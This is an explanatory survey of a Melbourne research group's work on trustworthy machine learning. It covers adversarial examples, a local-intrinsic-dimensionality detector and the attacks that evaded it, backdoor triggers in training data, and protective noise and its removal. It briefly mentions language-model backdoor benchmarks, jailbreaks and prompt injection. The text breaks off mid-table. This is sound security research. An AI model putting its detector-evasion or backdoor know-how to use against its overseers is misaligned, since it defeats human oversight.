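# Sarah Erfani's research group and collaborators in trustworthy machine learning

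## Who works with whom, and the basic ideas they share

Sarah Erfani is a professor of computing at the University of Melbourne. Her field, trustworthy machine learning, studies programs that learn from data and how people can deliberately make them fail, for instance by retouching a photograph until a classifier misreads it. Erfani has worked mostly on three problems, with a handful of doctoral students and senior colleagues. The first is the geometry of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly and on purpose so that a trained model gets them wrong. The second is how data owners can make their data useless to strangers who want to train on it. The third is the backdoor, a hidden rule that an attacker plants in a model during training.

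Erfani worked on anomaly detection before adversarial machine learning. Her Melbourne doctoral thesis, *Anomaly detection in participatory sensing networks* (2015), was about finding abnormal readings in networks where many people contribute measurements from their own devices. *Privacy-preserving collaborative anomaly detection for participatory sensing* (Erfani, Law and colleagues, 2014) had already addressed the privacy risk that arises when contributors hand their data to somebody else's online service. Anomaly detection is closely related to adversarial attack, because the people a fraud detector is meant to catch know about it and can adjust their behaviour until it learns to treat the wrong things as normal. The University of Melbourne gives this as the reason for its research into adversarial machine learning.

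From 2022 to 2024 Erfani held a DECRA, an early-career fellowship of the Australian Research Council, worth 466,000 Australian dollars, for work on anomaly detection "in Hostile Environments". When she won the Women in AI Award for defence and intelligence in 2024, she said her reason for the work was "fostering trust and confidence in AI systems" (Campbell, 2024, *ADM+S Associate Investigator Sarah Erfani receives Women in AI Award*). She added that people are more likely to use AI if they feel assured that others build it responsibly. In December 2025 she received a Young Tall Poppy Award for research on AI safety assurance. At that time the Centre of Excellence for Automated Decision-Making and Society (ADM+S, 2025), a national research centre with a node at Melbourne, still listed her as an associate professor, but its page on the doctoral student Afsaneh Hasanebrahimi now lists her as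 a professor.

### Supervision and co-authorship

"Group" here means people linked by joint supervision and repeated co-authorship, who do not all work in one laboratory. Much of their work is connected with two institutions, the University of Melbourne's AI Assurance Lab and ADM+S. Christopher Leckie, a Melbourne professor, leads the lab, and its *People* page lists Erfani and James Bailey, another Melbourne professor, among the researchers. The lab draws on about forty academics and builds testbeds, which are tools for trying out attacks on a machine-learning system to see whether it withstands them. Australian defence department funding has supported this work. Research that consists largely of attacking systems can serve public trust, because nobody can give an assurance about a system without having attacked it first. Erfani is an associate investigator at ADM+S, where two of her former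 students have held research posts.

Erfani's group is easy to confuse with the Trustworthy Machine Learning and Reasoning lab (TMLR Group), co-directed by Feng Liu, who is also at Melbourne. That lab has branches in Hong Kong and Shanghai and its own students and partners, but the two groups share some students. TMLR Group's *Research Group* page lists Yuchen Luo as shared with Erfani, and Hesam Asadollahzadeh as shared with Erfani and Leckie. Liu is Jinhao Li's principal supervisor, and Erfani and Bailey are the other two supervisors.

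The three former students who matter most for what follows are Hanxun Huang, Hadi Dolatabadi and Yujing Jiang. Huang wrote his doctorate under Bailey, Erfani and Xingjun Ma, according to ADM+S's *Dr Hanxun Huang*, and has stayed at Melbourne as a postdoctoral fellow in generative AI. Dolatabadi was a doctoral student under Erfani and Leckie from 2019 to 2023. Dolatabadi (2026) then lists a postdoctoral post at ADM+S, a year and a half at Oracle working on language-model applications for healthcare, and, since 2025, a research job at Pluralis Research, a Melbourne company working on decentralised training. Less information is available about Jiang. Erfani lists Jiang among her completed doctoral students, jointly supervised with Bailey, and *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series* (Jiang, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives a Melbourne student address.

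Ma is the senior collaborator who left the University of Melbourne. Ma took a PhD there, stayed two years as a postdoctoral fellow, taught for a year and a half at Deakin University, also in Melbourne, and then moved to Fudan University in Shanghai. The University of Melbourne's *Dr Daniel Ma* page (Ma uses both first names) still lists Ma as an honorary fellow. The collaboration between Melbourne and Shanghai therefore began inside one department.

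Erfani's research students divide mostly between those she supervises with Bailey and those she supervises with Leckie, and her papers show a similar division. Of her sixteen completed students, eight had Bailey as the other supervisor, five had Leckie, and none had both. Her current students include Zaher Joukhadar and Xueqi Ma with Bailey, and Hasanebrahimi, Canaan Yung and Chen Wang with Leckie. The counts below come from her publication list, which stops in 2024. They include a paper listed twice only once, and treat a 2016 report and the 2017 workshop paper of the same title as one paper.

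| Co-author | Works with Erfani | of which with Bailey | with Ma | with Leckie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huang | 6 | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Jiang | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Dolatabadi | 7 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Houle | 7 | 6 | 4 | 1 |

The students' papers fall into two separate strands of collaboration. Huang and Jiang always wrote with Bailey and Ma, while Dolatabadi wrote only with Erfani and Leckie. Bailey and Leckie are both coauthors on five of Erfani's papers, all from 2016 to 2018.

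Michael Houle is the exception in the table. He developed the theory of local intrinsic dimensionality (LID), a measure of how many directions the data spreads in around one point, estimated from distances to near neighbours. Six of the seven works with Houle belong to Bailey's side, and the other, from 2021, has Leckie as a co-author. Sandamal Weerasinghe, a student of Erfani, Leckie and Tansu Alpcan, was also first author of two papers on LID without Houle, in 2021 and 2022. Erfani herself links the strands, and if any idea also does, it is LID.

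The count covers only papers that Erfani co-wrote, so it leaves out whatever Huang and Ma did without her, as well as everything since 2024. It also cannot show who had which idea. Author order is weak evidence of seniority and hardly any evidence of who came up with an idea. Erfani is in the middle of the author list on all sixteen papers with Huang, Jiang or Dolatabadi. The last place, which by custom often goes to the senior supervisor, went to Bailey eight times, Leckie seven times and Ma once.

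### The basic ideas, on one image classifier

An image classifier might sort small colour photographs into ten classes, such as cats, dogs, trucks and ships. Researchers in this field try almost everything first on CIFAR-10, a collection of 50,000 such photographs for training and 10,000 for testing. Each photograph is 32 pixels by 32, with three colour values per pixel, so the classifier receives it as 3,072 numbers. It then returns a probability for each class.

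Training means adjusting the classifier's numbers, called weights, until it does well on the training photographs. Researchers usually measure how well it does by the loss, −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the classifier gives to the correct label. A lower loss is better. If the classifier gives a photograph of a cat a probability of 0.9 for "cat", the loss is 0.105, and if it gives 0.01, the loss is 4.6. The training program calculates which direction to move each weight to lower the average loss, moves all the weights slightly, and repeats this many thousands of times. Researchers then measure clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test photographs that the classifier labels correctly.

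An attacker can hold the weights fixed and use the same calculation to find which direction *raises* the loss for each of the 3,072 numbers. Moving each number a little in that direction produces an adversarial example. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker allows, very often 8 of 255 brightness levels per colour value. In symbols, the attacker looks for the change δ that makes the loss on *x* + δ as large as possible while no entry of δ exceeds ε in size. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) calls such noise "imperceptible", which is nearly true at 8 levels.

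Small changes to many numbers in an image can add up to a large effect on a classifier. Suppose a classifier only adds up its inputs, and changing one number from darkest to brightest shifts the log-odds of "cat" by 0.05. Moving that number by 8 levels shifts them by less than 0.002, but moving all 3,072 numbers by 8 levels, each in the harmful direction, shifts them by about 4.8. That is enough to turn odds of 99 to 1 for "cat" into odds slightly against. Real classifiers are not simple sums, and Houle, Bailey and Erfani have worked for years on how far the number of dimensions explains these classifiers' vulnerability to small changes.

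An attacker who has the model's weights can compute these directions exactly. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit photographs and see the model's answers, and so has to estimate the directions.

The standard defence is adversarial training, which generates adversarial examples against the model as it learns and trains the model on them. For each photograph, an inner search looks for the δ that makes the loss largest, and the outer training adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. This works up to a point, but if the inner search uses ten steps, training takes roughly ten times as much computation as usual, and the model is generally somewhat less accurate on clean images. To reduce the computation, Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie trained on a coreset, a small weighted subset of the training data chosen to stand in for the whole.

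All this happens to a model whose training data is sound. In data poisoning, someone alters training examples to change what the model learns. For the photograph classifier, the motive may be hostile or protective.

In a backdoor attack, someone deliberately corrupts the training data so that they can later control the model's answers. Suppose an attacker gets hold of 500 of the 50,000 training photographs, pastes a small white square into a corner of each and relabels them all "truck". The classifier learns cats and dogs as before, but it also learns that a white square means "truck". The attacker can then paste the square, called the trigger, on any photograph to get that answer. The attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model gives the attacker's answer. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary inputs that the model classifies correctly. A competent attacker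 leaves clean accuracy almost unchanged, so testing the model on ordinary photographs doesn't reveal the backdoor. Attackers can also use other triggers and target other kinds of data. Jiang and colleagues used a generative model to make triggers for time series, such as sensor readings, where few people had studied the threat.

In the protective case, the data's owner alters it. Someone who posts family photographs and does not want a company to train on them can add a small change to each one, within a size limit like the attacker's, but chosen to make the training loss as *small* as possible. This change is called error-minimizing noise, and a photograph that carries it is an unlearnable example. Training adjusts a model's weights only in response to the loss that remains. If the noise alone is enough to predict the label, the loss drops to almost nothing, the weights stop changing, and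 the model never learns to recognize what is in the photographs, so it cannot classify clean ones later. Huang, Ma, Erfani and Bailey introduced the method in 2021, and in 2024 Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie published a way to defeat protections of this kind.

The white square and the error-minimizing noise are both shortcuts, easy patterns that predict the training labels without being what the task is about. Shortcuts can also occur without anyone planting them. If most of the ships in a collection were photographed on blue water, a classifier can do quite well by recognising blue water. *Reliable Deep Learning*, a doctoral thesis from the University of Maryland, calls such patterns spurious features and attributes to them much of the drop in performance when test data differ from training data. A model will generally learn the easy pattern if there is one. The attacker who uses the white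 square and the owner of an unlearnable photograph both rely on this tendency, and a defender can start looking for either kind of shortcut by checking for patterns that the model learned suspiciously easily.

### The move to large models

Almost all the work above was developed on classifiers of modest size. Since about 2024, researchers in the Bailey and Ma strand have extended it to much larger systems, particularly CLIP, a type of model trained on pairs of images and captions to place both in one space. Huang's recent papers, as listed on the University of Melbourne's *Dr Hanxun Huang* page, include one on each of the three earlier problems: adversarial attacks that transfer between CLIP models, detecting backdoor samples in CLIP's training data, and generating unlearnable examples from text descriptions. A 2026 paper also applies the geometric approach to detecting adversarial inputs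 in vision-language models. Huang reports that BackdoorLLM, a benchmark he helped build for backdoors in language models, won first prize in a 2025 competition run by the Center for AI Safety.

The broadest statement of the new programme is *Safety at Scale* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 706 papers on six kinds of system, including vision models, language models, image generators and agents, which are models that take actions with software tools. Its list of threats starts with adversarial attacks, data poisoning and backdoors. It then covers some that have no real counterpart in photograph classifiers, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that bypass a model's safety rules, and prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that the model reads as part of its work. The survey also describes any known defences against each threat.

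The survey has 48 authors, and only five give a Melbourne affiliation, including Huang, Erfani and Bailey, so it shouldn't be read as a statement of the group's own views. The first ten authors are all from Fudan. Leckie, Dolatabadi, Houle and Yujing Jiang are not on it (the Jiang at the end of the author list is Yu-Gang Jiang, of Fudan). Dolatabadi, Leckie's former student, now works mostly on optimisers and model designs for decentralised training, "with a pinch of adversarial ML to keep things safe".

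## Adversarial examples and the geometry of data

### Counting directions around a point

A CIFAR-10 photograph is a list of 3,072 numbers. Choosing those numbers at random produces static, because real photographs fill only a thin part of the space of possible images. From any one photograph, comparatively few directions lead to another plausible one. LID quantifies this for a single point by measuring how fast the number of neighbours grows with distance from it.

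Let F(*r*) be the probability that a randomly chosen data point lies within distance *r* of the point in question, and F′(*r*) the rate at which that probability grows with *r*. Houle's definition is then

LID = limit, as *r* → 0, of *r* F′(*r*) / F(*r*)

If the data fill a flat region of *m* dimensions evenly, F(*r*) is a constant times *r* to the power *m*, and the fraction equals *m*, which is 1 for a line and 2 for a sheet. Real data are less regular, so their LID need not be a whole number.

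Nobody knows F for a real collection of photographs, so researchers estimate LID from the distances *r*₁, …, *r*ₖ to the *k* nearest neighbours:

estimated LID = −1 / (mean of ln(*r*ᵢ / *r*ₖ))

If a point's four nearest neighbours are at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4, dividing each distance by the largest gives 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1. The logarithms of these ratios average −0.592, so the estimate is about 1.7. With neighbours at 3, 3.5, 3.8 and 4, the average is −0.118 and the estimate is about 8.5. The second estimate is higher because the neighbours crowd near the outer edge, as they do in a space of many dimensions, where nearly all of a ball's volume is close to its surface. Halving the radius of a disc leaves a quarter of its area, while halving the radius of a ten-dimensional ball leaves less than a thousandth of its volume.

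The four neighbours used for illustration are far too few for a measurement. Estimators generally need hundreds of neighbours to give stable results, according to *Intrinsic Dimensionality Estimation within Tight Localities* (Amsaleg, Chelly and colleagues, 2022), which Houle co-wrote without Erfani.

LID also has little to do with how many numbers describe each item. Furon (2020), in *An alternative proof of the vulnerability of retrieval in high intrinsic dimensionality*, estimated LID on six large collections. It was often above 30 for CIFAR and ImageNet photographs, which a neural network had first turned into lists of 2,048 numbers, and often below 5 for three other collections with 96 to 100 numbers per item.

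### Why more dimensions might make attack easier

Erfani, Bailey and Houle have argued since 2016 that high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) makes data easier to attack. They first made this argument in a technical report, *The Vulnerability of Learning to Adversarial Perturbation Increases with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2016), then presented it at a workshop under the same title (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2017). *High Intrinsic Dimensionality Facilitates Adversarial Attack* (Amsaleg, Bailey and colleagues, 2020) extended the argument to search systems that return the stored items most similar to a query.

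The argument concerns a nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives an input the label of the closest training example. To fool it, an attacker has to change the input so that an example with the wrong label becomes the closest. Suppose that example is currently the 100th nearest. If the LID around the input is ℓ, the number of neighbours within distance *r* grows roughly as *r* to the power ℓ, so the nearest neighbour is about (1/100)^(1/ℓ) times as far away as the 100th. The attacker therefore has to cover about 1 − (1/100)^(1/ℓ) of the distance to the 100th neighbour, which is 60 per cent at an LID of 5 but only 9 per cent at an LID of 50.

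The formula requires the distances from the input to the data points to behave like independent draws from one continuous distribution that looks like a power of *r* close to zero. It is exact only in the limit, as the number of data points grows without bound. The attacker must also be able to reach the chosen spot, which may be impossible if a neural network turns each image into a list of features and the attack works on those features, because there may be no image that produces the features the attacker wants.

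Furon, a co-author of the 2016 and 2020 versions, later corrected the 2020 paper's claim that an attacker who makes a change slightly larger than the formula gives is sure to succeed. Furon derived the full distribution of the change needed and showed that such an attacker succeeds only with some probability. In the example above, a change of exactly the size the formula gives works about 37 times in 100. At an LID of 50, increasing the change from 9 to 13 per cent of the gap raises that to about 90. The mean, median and most likely value of the required change still all shrink as LID rises. The corrected model also closely fitted the six collections, four of which had a billion points each. It was less accurate mainly where a query probably had a few near-duplicates in the collection, which breaks the assumption of a single distribution.

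The larger gap is between nearest-neighbour classifiers and neural networks. The argument is only an analogy for neural networks, because they do not label photographs by looking up the closest one. *Effect of Ambient-Intrinsic Dimension Gap on Adversarial Vulnerability* gives a competing account, which attributes imperceptible attacks to the difference between the number of pixels and the intrinsic dimension of the data. It proves that, in two-layer networks, this difference leaves a normally trained model more vulnerable in directions that lead away from real data. With the number of pixels fixed, a *lower* intrinsic dimension widens the difference, so the two accounts seem to make opposite predictions. They don't strictly contradict each other, since they deal with different classifiers and kinds of perturbation, but neither shows that high or low dimension makes models unsafe in general.

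### The 2018 detector and its critics

A more practical idea was to use LID to detect adversarial examples. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2018), Ma, Li and colleagues, including Erfani, Houle and Bailey, reasoned that an attacker can change every pixel and so pushes an image slightly off the thin region where real photographs lie. The image's neighbours then come from several parts of the data and spread in more directions than the neighbours of an ordinary photograph. Simpler measures can miss this. In one constructed case, an ordinary point and an adversarial point had the same number of neighbours at the same average distance, but their LIDs were about 1.5 and 4.4.

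The detector works on the classifier's internal activations, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. For every layer, from the early filters to the final probabilities, it compares an image's activations with those of 100 normal images and estimates LID from the 20 or 30 nearest. On CIFAR-10 this gave 26 LID values per image. A simple logistic regression classifier then learned to separate adversarial images from normal ones and from images with random noise of the same size. Without the noisy images, the detector might have learned only to detect that an image had been altered.

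Ma and colleagues tried five attacks on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and SVHN (digits from house-number signs). The scores below are AUC, the percentage chance that the detector ranks a random adversarial image as more suspicious than a random harmless one, so guessing would score 50.

| Attack | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | SVHN |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step (FGM) | 96.9 | 82.4 | 97.6 |
| Repeated steps, stopping at the first error (BIM-a) | 99.6 | 82.5 | 87.6 |
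| A fixed number of repeated steps (BIM-b) | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Changing a few influential pixels (JSMA) | 92.2 | 95.9 | 95.1 |
| Searching for the smallest change that works (Opt) | 99.2 | 98.9 | 97.6 |

LID outperformed the two rival measures, alone or combined, in all fifteen of these tests. On CIFAR-10, a detector trained only on the one-step attack still scored 93.3 against Opt, the strongest of the five attacks. Adversarial images were easiest to distinguish in the network's last layers.

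Ma and colleagues also tested their detector against an attack designed to lower an image's LID while fooling the classifier. The attack failed every time against the full detector. They did not present the method as a defence, and left robust detection, including against attacks of varying confidence, to future work.

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) explained why that attack had failed. An attack of this kind follows the gradient, the direction in which a small step helps most. But an image's nearest neighbours change as it moves, so the direction that lowers LID for the current neighbours is a poor guide to where LID is actually low. The attack's failure therefore did not show that the detector couldn't be evaded. Athalye and colleagues then ignored the detector and made high-confidence adversarial examples, images that the classifier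 gets wrong by a wide margin. Changes of at most about 4 brightness levels in 255 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 2 per cent. The detector passed 97 per cent of these images as harmless, compared with 98 per cent of untouched ones.

That result left open whether training on high-confidence examples would fix the detector. Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) tested this in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces* by training the detector on examples from the same attack, and at the same confidence, as the test examples. On CIFAR-10 it caught 89 per cent of the lowest-confidence examples from the Opt attack and 40 per cent of the highest-confidence ones. It caught between 41 and 65 per cent of examples from a related attack that the original 2018 paper had not tested. Training on a mixture of confidence levels gave worse results, with detection below 45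 per cent throughout.

Lu and colleagues also tested transferred examples, which an attacker makes on one network and uses on another. On CIFAR-10 the detector caught only 1 per cent of the lowest-confidence transferred images, but this matters little because the classifier still labelled 96 per cent of them correctly. The more serious failure was on MNIST, where about two thirds of the highest-confidence images from the newer attack both fooled the classifier and got past the detector.

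LID still carries some information in these experiments. When Lu and colleagues matched the training to the attack, AUC on CIFAR-10 never fell below 81, well above guessing, although a detector that misses more than half of all attacks is no protection. The signal also has some theoretical support. In *Local Intrinsic Dimensionality Signals Adversarial Perturbations*, Weerasinghe, Alpcan, Erfani, Leckie and colleagues (2021) derived lower and upper limits on the LID of a point after it is moved, and showed that the lower limit tends to rise with the size of the move. This helps least against very small changes, which are the ones attackers most want to make. Athalye and colleagues asked whether high LID is a basic property of adversarial examples or a by-product of certain attacks, and their result favours the by-product. LID describes the geometry of many adversarial examples fairly well,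 but it will not stop an attacker who knows about the detector, or even one who doesn't but aims for high confidence.

### Adversarial examples that resemble clean data

Detectors like this one assume that adversarial images come from a different distribution than real ones. *AdvFlow* (Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie, 2020) is a black-box attack built to test that assumption. It uses a normalizing flow, a model that learns to turn random numbers into realistic images and can also run backwards, from image to numbers. The attack searches for adversarial images among those the flow can produce near the original. The changes follow the lines of a face or an object, whereas most attacks add something like grain.

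Dolatabadi and colleagues also tested AdvFlow against the LID detector of Ma and colleagues, so Erfani helped to write both the detector and the attack on it. On CIFAR-10, the LID detector scored an AUC of 78.7 against an earlier black-box attack and 57.6 against AdvFlow. The scores of two other detectors fell from about 98 to about 67. As a control, they ran the same attack with a flow that had never seen real images. The LID detector's score rose to 84.4, which is good evidence that learning from clean data makes the attack harder to detect. LID was an exception on SVHN, where it scored 57.7 against the older attack, barely better than guessing, and 61.1 against AdvFlow.

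Adversarial training made the attack less successful, even though its examples resembled real data. With changes limited to 8 brightness levels, the attack fooled an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier 99 per cent of the time, but adversarially trained ones only about 41 per cent of the time. Against the adversarially trained classifiers, it still succeeded slightly more often than the three other attacks in the comparison.

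### Adversarial training on part of the data

Adversarial training has withstood attacks better than detection has. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven, not including adversarial training, worked only by making gradients useless to the attacker. The version of adversarial training they studied kept 47 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attack, while most of the other defences fell below 10 per cent. Adversarial training's main drawback is still the computation it takes.

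One way to save time is to make each example in a single step, but that can collapse during training, with accuracy under attack suddenly dropping to zero. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2022), in *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training*, kept the full attack and used fewer photographs. Each training photograph pulls the model's weights in some direction, its gradient, and training follows the sum of these pulls. If a small subset with suitable weights has nearly the same sum, training on the subset should lead to nearly the same model. In symbols, the method looks for a subset S and weights γ that make

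‖ Σ (all *i*) *g*ᵢ − Σ (*j* in S) γⱼ *g*ⱼ ‖

as small as possible, where *g*ᵢ is the gradient from photograph *i*.

For adversarial training, the method has to compute each gradient on the attacked version of the photograph. Danskin's theorem justifies this by showing that the gradient of the worst-case loss is the ordinary gradient taken at the worst case. The program first trains on all the data for a while. It then periodically attacks the whole training set, uses the attacked images to pick a new coreset, and trains only on that until the next selection. Finding the best subset is intractable, so the program chooses examples greedily.

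With coresets containing 50 per cent of CIFAR-10 and 30 per cent of SVHN, training usually took less than half the time. Dolatabadi and colleagues reported an overall speed-up of two to three times, with a slight loss of accuracy on both clean and attacked images. An earlier version, *ℓ∞-Robustness and Beyond* (2021), reported similar results. The method also works with different measures of the size of a change, including one that approximates how different two images look to people. The single-step shortcut does not easily extend to these measures.

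Dolatabadi and colleagues proved that the final loss comes close to the best possible one if the coreset's gradients stay close to those of the full dataset, but the proof assumes a convex loss, shaped like a single bowl, which neural networks don't have. They measured robustness using attacks similar to those used in training, so the small drop in accuracy they report may not hold against stronger or unfamiliar attacks. However, they did test the version based on human perception against unfamiliar attacks, and its accuracy stayed competitive. The same three researchers combined coresets with LID in COLLIDER, a defence against backdoors.

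### A quantum proposal

In 2023 Erfani and Leckie wrote *Towards quantum enhanced adversarial robustness in machine learning* with Maxwell West, Muhammad Usman and other physicists. It reviews the much more speculative defence of running the classifier on a quantum computer. The hope is that a quantum classifier relies on different features of an image, so that adversarial examples made on an ordinary network would not transfer to it. This would offer less protection against an attacker who can query the quantum model itself. Hardware is also an obstacle, because quantum computers make frequent errors and loading an image of thousands of numbers into one takes a lot of computation. Much of the evidence comes from simulations of small quantum computers on ordinary ones. As of 2026, the proposal is still a direction for research.

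### From detector to training goal

In *LDReg* (2024), Huang, Erfani, Ma, Houle, Bailey and Ricardo Campello apply LID to self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from unlabelled images, for instance by giving two crops of one photograph similar internal descriptions. Such a model can end up describing everything with too few independent features. This can happen locally even when the descriptions as a whole seem varied, in which case a global measure misses it. *LDReg* adds a term to the training loss that rewards higher LID around each point, and the resulting descriptions work better for later tasks such as classification. However, the 2016 argument implies that higher LID should make nearest-neighbour search over those descriptions easier to attack. Making the descriptions more useful could therefore reduce robustness, and it would be worth testing for this before using such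 a model for search.

GeoDetect, Huang's 2026 work on vision-language models, again uses the geometric approach for detection. The history of the 2018 detector suggests that GeoDetect should be judged by how well it works against attackers who know its design. Other recent work measures the threat at scale. A 2025 project involving Huang and Ma, but not Erfani, tested adversarially trained classifiers on a million images, where researchers had usually used a few thousand. *X-Transfer* (2025), which Erfani co-wrote, showed that a single perturbation can fool many different CLIP models.

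## Making personal data useless for training

*Unlearnable Examples* (Huang, Ma and colleagues, 2021) introduced error-minimizing noise as a way for owners to make their photographs useless for training. The co-authors included Erfani, Bailey and Yisen Wang of Peking University. The team assumed that owners can alter only their own data and cannot interfere with the training. Owners also get only one attempt, because they cannot change copies that strangers have already made.

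### How error-minimizing noise works

Mathematically, the method differs from adversarial training by one word. Write L(*x* + δ, *y*) for a network's loss on a photograph *x* with noise δ and label *y*, and θ for the network's weights. The two problems are then

adversarial training: min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(*x* + δ, *y*) ]

error-minimizing noise: min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of L(*x* + δ, *y*) ]

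where no entry of δ may exceed the budget ε. In the min-min problem the noise and the weights both change to lower the same loss.

For CIFAR-10, the program starts with an untrained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, and repeats three steps:

1. It trains the network for ten steps on photographs that carry their current noise.
2. It holds the network fixed and adjusts the noise on every photograph in 20 small steps. Each step moves each colour value by 0.8 of a brightness level in whichever direction lowers the loss, and the program trims any total change above 8 levels.
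3. It counts how many of the noisy photographs the network gets wrong, and stops once that is below 1 per cent.

The owner then discards the network and publishes the noisy photographs. The network trains only a little in each round, probably because a fully trained one would already recognize cats, leaving little error for the noise to reduce.

With the loss −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the network gives the correct label, training on a photograph pushes up the score for that label in proportion to 1 − *p*. A photograph with a *p* of 0.1 has 90 times the effect of one with a *p* of 0.99, so the network learns little from a photograph whose loss is already low. A stranger's network starts untrained, so its loss on the protected photographs is high at first, but it falls quickly because the noise is easier to learn than the content.

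Huang and colleagues made two forms of noise. Sample-wise noise is different for every photograph, while class-wise noise uses one pattern per class, so every photograph of a cat carries the same pattern. Making class-wise noise for CIFAR-10 takes about 10 per cent as long as training a classifier, compared with 60 per cent for sample-wise noise. Class-wise noise is also easier to expose, since the pattern should start to show if someone averages many photographs of one class.

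### Results on objects and faces

The test collections included CIFAR-100, which resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and 100 classes from ImageNet, a collection of larger web photographs. The budget was 8 brightness levels, or 16 for ImageNet. The table gives a ResNet-18's clean accuracy, in per cent, after training on unaltered photographs and on fully protected ones.

| Collection | Unaltered | Sample-wise noise | Unaltered | Class-wise noise |
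|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 96.0 | 8.2 | 96.0 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 19.9 | 95.0 | 16.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.0 | 14.8 | 70.5 | 4.0 |
| ImageNet, 100 classes | 60.4 | 12.2 | 76.5 | 2.7 |

Random guessing would score about 10 per cent with ten classes and 1 per cent with a hundred. The sample-wise ImageNet test had a lower starting accuracy because it used only a fifth of the photographs. Noise made with a ResNet-18 also worked against three other network designs. It worked least well against VGG-11, an older design, which reached 29 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise.

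In the face recognition study, Huang and colleagues added protective noise to all the training photographs of 50 of the 10,575 people in WebFace. They made the noise using photographs of 100 other people from a different collection, as a user with no access to the company's data would have to. A network trained on the protected and unprotected photographs together recognized the 50 protected people in 16 per cent of their clean test photographs and everyone else in 86 per cent.

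Protection was much weaker against face verification, where a system decides whether two photographs show the same person. The network had learned from the other 10,525 people how to compare faces, and it could apply this to the protected 50. Verification failed only when every face in the collection carried noise, with AUC falling from 99.8 to 53.2, close to guessing.

### Erfani's case for a "digital right"

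Erfani (2021) presented the method to the public that June in *Blocking AI to keep your personal data your own*. Erfani wrote that people have a "digital right" to control their own data and should be able to protect it as they protect their houses. The method works because deep-learning models are "lazy learners" that ignore an example if training on it brings no gain. If people added the noise to their photographs before posting them, a facial recognition system trained on those photographs would fail to recognize those people on CCTV. Erfani thought that an app for everyone was feasible but needed a lot more work.

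Such an app would protect people only if networks really don't learn from data that is easy to fit, the noise still works after a data collector processes the photographs, and enough of a person's photographs contain it.

### Whether networks ignore easy examples

Networks gain very little from protected photographs. In one test by Huang and colleagues, a network trained on a random fifth of CIFAR-10 reached 84.3 per cent accuracy. Adding the other four fifths, protected with sample-wise noise, raised this to only 86.9 per cent.

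The network learns class-wise noise very well and uses it as a shortcut, so "ignoring" is not quite the right word. After about 15 passes through the data, even random class-wise noise, not adjusted to lower the loss, stopped a network from learning useful features. A trainer could get round random noise by stopping early, but error-minimizing noise kept clean accuracy below 23 per cent throughout training.

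Noise that raises the loss can also protect data. Huang and colleagues had found sample-wise adversarial noise ineffective, but *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (2021), by Liam Fowl and colleagues, used adversarial noise that pushes each image towards a chosen wrong class. In the same face recognition setting and with a budget of 8 levels, this cut accuracy on protected people to 8 per cent, half the accuracy under error-minimizing noise. Shortcuts are therefore a better general explanation than laziness. A shortcut protects a photograph only while it is easier to learn than the photograph's content, and a data collector can change which is easier.

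### Removing the noise

Huang and colleagues tried several ways of processing the photographs. Mixup, which blends pairs of photographs and their labels during training, raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 with sample-wise noise from 20 to 59 per cent, but had almost no effect on class-wise noise. Adversarial training weakened the protection more, with accuracy reaching about 85 per cent. Tripling the noise to 24 levels lowered that only to 79 per cent.

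Fu, He and colleagues (2022) explained the failure in *Robust Unlearnable Examples*. Adversarial training adds changes that raise the loss, which counteract noise chosen to lower it. On CIFAR-10 protected with 8 levels of error-minimizing noise, a network trained adversarially with a budget of 1 level reached only 22 per cent accuracy. Accuracy rose to 71 per cent with 2 levels and 88.6 per cent with 4, compared with 89.5 per cent for the same training on unaltered photographs.

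Fu and colleagues therefore built the trainer's attack into the making of the noise:

min over θ of the average of [ min over δ of ( max over η of L(*x* + δ + η, *y*) ) ]

Here δ is the owner's noise and η is the change that adversarial training will add. The owner's budget has to be larger than the trainer's, because otherwise η can cancel δ exactly and the worst-case loss can't be lower than the loss on the original photograph. The program also has to average over random crops and other routine alterations, because without this the noise gave no protection against adversarial training.

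Robust noise of 8 levels reduced accuracy after adversarial training with a budget of 4 levels from 89.5 to 48.2 per cent. That is a real improvement, but the accuracy is still far above guessing. The robust noise was also less effective than the original noise against ordinary training, leaving accuracy at 27 per cent rather than 13.

The next challenge came from Erfani herself. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2023), in *The Devil's Advocate*, which they presented at the SatML conference in 2024, proposed removing the noise before training. They used a diffusion model, which generates images by starting with random noise and removing it in small steps. Their method first mixes each protected photograph with random noise:

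mixed image = √α × protected photograph + √(1 − α) × random noise

α is chosen so that the random noise hides the protective noise but leaves the subject recognizable. The diffusion model then removes both kinds of noise. It can restore the subject without the protective noise because it has learned what ordinary photographs look like. The collector does this once and can then train any network on the cleaned images.

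Dolatabadi and colleagues tested seven protections, but only five of them on ImageNet. The table gives clean accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-18, which reached 94.5 on unaltered CIFAR-10 and 80.1 on the unaltered ImageNet classes.

| Protection | CIFAR-10, protected | CIFAR-10, purified | ImageNet, protected | ImageNet, purified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimizing noise | 24.9 | 91.0 | 1.8 | 72.8 |
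| Robust error-minimizing noise | 20.5 | 88.5 | 13.3 | 39.8 |
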